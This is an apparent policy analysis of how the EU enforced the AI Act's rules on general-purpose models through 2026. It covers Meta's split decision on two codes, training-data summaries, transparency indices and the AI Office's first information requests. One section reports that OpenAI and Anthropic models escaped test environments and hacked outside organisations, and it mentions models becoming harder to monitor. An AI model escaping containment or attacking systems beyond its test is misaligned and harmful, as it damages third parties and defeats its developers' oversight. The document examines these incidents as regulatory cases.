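Meta rejected the GPAI Code a year before the Commission could fine anyone under the relevant rules, and signed the Labelling Code five days before fines for new systems could begin. Under both sets of rules, the maximum fine for a company of Meta's size is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover. Meta's revenue was $56.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, its yearly revenue would be about $225 billion, and the maximum fine would be almost $6.8 billion.

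However, the prospect of fines was probably not enough by itself to change Meta's mind, because Meta signed only one of the two codes in July 2026. The Commission's power to fine providers of new general-purpose AI models began on the same Sunday as the labelling duties. Meta was releasing new models, so the later date for older ones did not fully protect it.

By then, however, signing the GPAI Code would have required Meta to reverse its position publicly. Kaplan had said publicly that Europe was on the wrong path, and a company may keep to such a position even after its original reasons have weakened. Meta had made no comparable statement about the Labelling Code. A nearer enforcement date might therefore have led Meta to sign the GPAI Code in 2025, before it had taken a public position against it.

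### What the comparison can separate

The two decisions in July 2026 involved the same company and the same governments. Meta's general relations with Brussels were at least as bad as before. On 10 July the Commission preliminarily found that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook broke the Digital Services Act, and Meta signed the Labelling Code 18 days later. A company can therefore sign one of the Commission's codes while in a dispute with it.

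Washington's attitude alone cannot explain the difference either. The Trump administration preferred a lighter approach to AI throughout this period, and in September it presented its own pact, which Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts with the EU's rules. If the administration's hostility to European regulation had kept Meta from signing any code on AI, Meta would not have signed this one. Politics could still have influenced which code Meta signed, because an American company may find it easier to defend a promise to label deepfakes than a promise to report on its most advanced models to foreign officials.

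Meta may have signed the Labelling Code for several reasons. The code was probably cheaper for Meta, partly because it matched the company's existing methods. It also dealt more clearly with the complaint about measures beyond the Act, offered one accepted method where several authorities would be judging, and covered a subject that was easier to explain to the public. Each of these reasons favoured signing, so one company's choice can't show which was decisive.

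Other companies' choices show that the Labelling Code was not the easier code for everyone. Of the 21 full signatories of the GPAI Code in September 2026, 11 had signed at least one section of the Labelling Code by November. Amazon and IBM had accepted the GPAI Code's safety chapter but were among the ten that had not signed the Labelling Code, which Meta was willing to join. xAI had signed neither section of the Labelling Code, although it had signed the part of the GPAI Code that probably demands the most work.

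## Conduct of signatories and holdouts, August 2025 to December 2026

From August 2025 to August 2026, AI providers had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce with fines. The public can see little of how providers behaved, because most of the documents the GPAI Code calls for go only to the AI Office. Outsiders can, however, check whether a provider has published a summary of its training content, which Article 53 requires of both signatories and holdouts.

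### Training summaries

The Commission's template for the summary is a six-page form in which a provider identifies itself and its model, lists its data sources (public and private datasets, web pages, user data and synthetic data), and explains how it dealt with copyright reservations and illegal content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, drew up 242 criteria for grading these summaries. By 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began, they had found only five to grade, despite an exhaustive search. They wrote that none of the major providers had published a summary, although many had released updated models.

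Some of these companies may have thought they had more time. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and they could argue that an update counts as part of the older model. That argument would not work for an entirely new model.

By late August 2026, many developers had still published only sketchy information or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Most large providers had signed a code meant to show that they complied with Article 53, yet in January they had not done the part of Article 53 that the code leaves out. Under both economic models, companies put less effort into promises that nobody checks. Anyone could check whether the developers had published this information, but the fact that nobody could impose a penalty seems to have mattered more.

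The summaries may be an unusually hard test, because a detailed list of sources could help a rights holder sue. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to be secretive about their data. Orr finds the same reluctance in California, where a law has required a similar summary since January 2026. In its California disclosure, OpenAI names broad categories, such as publicly available internet sources and licensed datasets, but doesn't tell copyright holders whether it used their work.

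xAI went to court against the Californian law, arguing that it would have to reveal trade secrets. A federal court ruled against the company in March 2026, and xAI appealed. Since xAI had also refused the GPAI Code's transparency and copyright chapters, its resistance to disclosure is evidently not just a quarrel with Brussels. But OpenAI, which signed the whole code, gave Californians little detail either.

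Smaller developers often claim to comply without explaining how. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined references to the Act on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Publishers typically claimed compliance, passed responsibility to users or classified their model's risk, often in a couple of sentences. Some may be relying on the exemption for open models. To qualify, a developer must not only upload the model but also allow unrestricted use and modification, and publish information about its training and architecture. Exempt developers must still publish the training summary.

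### Safety documents and access to models

It is harder to judge from outside whether companies kept their safety promises. The final code requires companies to publish only summaries of their safety documents, and not in every case, so a missing document doesn't prove that a company broke a promise.

Some signs suggest that the code influenced what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that Google's latest safety framework covers harmful manipulation, one of the four risks the code singles out, though Google may have had other reasons to include it. Having a published framework does not distinguish signatories from holdouts, since Meta had one before it refused to sign.

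Signing did not guarantee quick cooperation either. Anthropic had signed the whole code, but according to The Next Web, the EU sought access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, for months before the company agreed in June 2026. The delay was not necessarily a breach, because the Commission did not yet have the power to require access. Virkkunen said in a June reply to a member of the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory, where necessary, once the AI Office had its full powers in August (Pisonero Hernández, 2026, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

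Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that, as of July 2025, the Commission planned to make up for the lack of those powers by relying on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during the year before full enforcement. But the Commission did not announce the panel's appointment until 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

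### Do signatories disclose more?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is one of two studies that compare what signatories and other developers publish about their models. It grades large developers on a 100-point scale. Signatories, including xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average, mostly because they disclosed more about what happens to their models after release. The researchers suggest that companies may publish documentation, as the code encourages, to please the AI Office. But the code had been public for only five months, and the comparison cannot show whether signing made companies more open or whether more open companies were more willing to sign.

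Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, compared a larger set of models. They work for Bundesdruckerei, a German state-owned company, and built their benchmark to help public authorities choose a language model. For the transparency part, they asked 21 questions about each of 39 models from 13 providers. They took 20 of the questions from the code's requirements, mainly its standard documentation form.

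Each answer earned up to two points, so the maximum was 42. Two team members scored the models independently, using only the providers' websites, model cards (short public descriptions of a model) and technical papers. An AI tool then scored the models, and a team member reviewed the 27.4% of cases in which its scores differed from the human scores.

Eighteen of the models came from four signatories: Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The other 21 came from providers that had not signed. The last row of the table is calculated from the published averages.

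| Part of the score | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing power and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| Total out of 42 | 27.6 | 26.3 |
| Total out of 40, without the question on signing | 25.6 | 26.3 |

Signatories lead by 1.3 points because one of the 21 questions is whether the provider has signed the GPAI Code, and a signature earns two points. Without that question, they would be 0.7 points behind. Dalerci and colleagues attribute the lead almost entirely to information on use and deployment, but that information adds only about one point.

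The same pattern holds for individual models. Two of Meta's Llama models scored 31, the same as the best models from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, although Meta received no points for signing. The highest score, 38, went to Apertus 70B from Swiss AI, which had not signed the code but had designed the model to comply with the AI Act.

However, these figures are poor evidence that signing makes companies less open. A developer that publishes a model's weights has to explain how to obtain them and reveals the model's architecture, whether or not it supports the code. Dalerci and colleagues suggest that non-signatories did better in several areas because more of their models were open-weight releases. Companies that sell access to their models need terms of use and descriptions of intended uses, which probably explains the signatories' lead in that area.

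Open weights are only part of the explanation, because many of the signatories' models in the sample, such as Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi, are open too. The models' age also matters, because GPT-4o and the Llama 3.2 models date from 2024, before the code was finished, so their documentation cannot show how companies behaved after deciding whether to sign.

The study also scores public documentation, which the code does not require. Signatories must complete the documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, but the code only encourages them to consider publishing it, so a company could comply fully and still score badly. Customers and researchers need public information, though, and both signatories and holdouts provided little of it on the most sensitive subjects. Only seven of the 39 models came with full documentation of how the developer had selected and prepared the training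 data, and 33 came with no information on energy consumption.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whistleblowers could be particularly useful, since employees may know whether a company follows its safety framework when nobody outside does.

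The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes supervision before that as very cooperative. In his reading of the requests, the Office expected providers to have prepared their documentation and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, a holdout has to measure its own methods against the code it rejected.

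Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of their models after release. The drafters had left companies some freedom on security and outside evaluation, and the Commission may learn from the answers how companies use it.

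Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already had a "very close dialogue" with some in recent months. This seems a sensible use of a small staff, and it rewards companies that cooperate early. But outsiders can't tell whether the spared companies had signed the code or had given the Commission the same information it was demanding from others.

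The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that, after a year of voluntary contact, had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. In 2018, 19 of the 33 hosting companies the Commission contacted about terrorist content sent no data, and the Commission could do little about it. It can now send AI companies a second request if they don't answer the first, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine.

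### What the AI Office learned about the incidents

In the summer of 2026, two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems. The code gives signatories at most 15 days to send the AI Office a first report on a serious incident.

OpenAI and Anthropic apparently told the Commission about their incidents before they told the public. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an online article whose original publisher is unclear, quotes a Commission official saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally". The quotation is plausible because *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters story by Foo from the same day, reported that officials had confirmed talks with both companies. Euractiv had also reported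 that OpenAI notified the EU of its incident under the AI Act.

This suggests that the reporting channel worked to some extent. It does not show that the companies met the deadlines, because neither they nor the Commission seems to have published the notification dates. A company could inform the Commission before the public and still be late. It is also unclear whether Anthropic sent a formal incident report or contacted officials less formally.

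The two companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. On 14 October, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the Office had started to enforce the rules and had sent requests on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models.

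According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked the two companies in November for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, so it was using the case to learn about a risk beyond the incidents.

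#### Does the Act cover models under test?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model is on the market, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how the rule applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. The company meant to run a laboratory test, but the model attacked organisations that had no part in it.

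Some lawyers told Constantin's publication that the exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, from a Bloomberg article, that people familiar with the Commission's preparations think the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's case would be stronger for a model already on the market, because the exemption covers only what happens before then.

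If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not fine a company for a careless test of an unreleased model, even if it had promised in the code to manage such risks. The promise would then be as hard to enforce as Twitter's commitments on fact-checking.

Another difficulty is that the first incidents happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to impose fines began, although the underlying duties were already a year old. The Commission may find it easier to act against a failure that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company did not correct.

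### Have holdouts faced more scrutiny?

The Commission had said that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information. The public record cannot show whether this has happened. The only named companies the Commission is known to have questioned are OpenAI and Anthropic, and both had signed the code. They drew its attention because of the incidents, so their cases reveal little about how it treats signatories with no such incidents.

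In August, Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, and none replied immediately. According to Constantin, Virkkunen later told the AI Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. That description could include Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers, but it does not confirm that any of them received a request.

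The code had only 21 full signatories in August 2026, and xAI had not signed the copyright chapter. If more than 30 companies received copyright questions, at least ten had not signed that chapter. The Commission therefore did not limit its scrutiny to companies that had volunteered for it, although *The AI Act's GPAI Code* had warned that it might.

But the Commission picked these companies for their conduct, and signatories that had published no summary could be on the list too. Holdouts might be overrepresented because they disclosed less, rather than because the Commission was stricter with them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing how the Commission treated a signatory and a holdout that had both failed to publish a summary.

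The Commission's investigations of Meta's platforms and X do not settle the matter, because they fall under the Digital Services Act and some began before the GPAI Code existed.

Secrecy also weakens the incentive to sign. In the compliance model, a provider signs partly because it expects holdouts to receive closer scrutiny. If the Commission treats holdouts more strictly in private, other providers will not know. They have to rely on its 2025 announcement, and the visible cases since then have involved signatories. A company following the news in December 2026 could reasonably conclude that an incident attracts far more attention than a refusal to sign.

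### Can the Commission follow through?

#### Staff and procedure

Virkkunen replied in June 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The Next Web reported in July that the unit responsible for the new powers had 36 people. The difference may be due to the date or counting method, but either number is small for a unit that has to assess the world's most advanced models.

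The unit can get help from the scientific panel, whose 60 members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, two of the experts who led the drafting of the GPAI Code. The European Commission's procedural rules, adopted in final form on 20 July, let it appoint panel members to evaluate a model without a separate selection procedure. A provider can object if it doubts an expert's independence. The panel helps make up for the Office's limited staff, though most panel members have other jobs.

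Under the same rules, the Commission can demand information, evaluate models and order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, so a lack of proceedings does not prove that it has been inactive. The Commission may also impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, and any step in its investigation interrupts that period, according to the version of the rules published by the Future of Life Institute.

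#### Postponement and American pressure

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which include some systems used in areas such as employment and education. According to Uuk, certain users of these systems must assess their effect on fundamental rights from 2 December 2027. Companies that had asked the EU to "stop the clock" got only a partial delay, because the amendment did not postpone enforcement of the rules on general-purpose AI models, which matter most to the leading developers.

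The decision has mixed implications for the Commission's credibility. The Commission kept to the August date for model providers despite the lobbying. But companies saw that the EU would change deadlines already written into the Act, so lobbying for another change may still seem worthwhile.

American pressure also continued. The Next Web reported that Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms. The AI Office still sent its first requests for information the following month. Such a request burdens an American company much less than a large fine, so this shows only that the threat did not stop the early stages of enforcement.

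In November, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU hoped that a weakened Trump would make a global agreement on AI easier. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw an opening for talks with American lawmakers but did not expect quick results. Seeking an agreement with the country whose companies it was investigating could make the EU cautious about fines. It could also make enforcement more useful, since the Commission would have a stronger case for international rules if its own rules worked.

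#### Critics and the Commission's answers

In an open letter to EU leaders, the civil-society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for full enforcement of the AI Act and the GPAI Code. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Those who joined them included two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

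Their more fundamental objection was that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about computing power and safety test results. This is a serious weakness. Under the hate-speech code, outside organisations could report posts and record how platforms responded, but no comparable group can inspect an unreleased AI model. The Commission now has the power to do so itself, but in its first requests it still mostly asked companies to describe their own practices.

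Other critics thought the law itself was inadequate. MLex reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the EU should amend the Act to cover risks that arise while a model is still being tested. If the exemption applies, stronger enforcement alone would not address those risks.

The Commission mainly answered by pointing to its actions. Virkkunen told her Dublin audience that enforcement had begun, and the Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models that escape human control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and self-improving AI. It has not publicly committed to every step the open letter demanded. It could hardly promise fines before it finished examining the evidence, but it could disclose more about how many companies it has questioned and how many have answered.

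On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson who said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Even if the Commission opens proceedings soon, a fine could take much longer. In the case against X, the first penalty came almost two years after proceedings opened.
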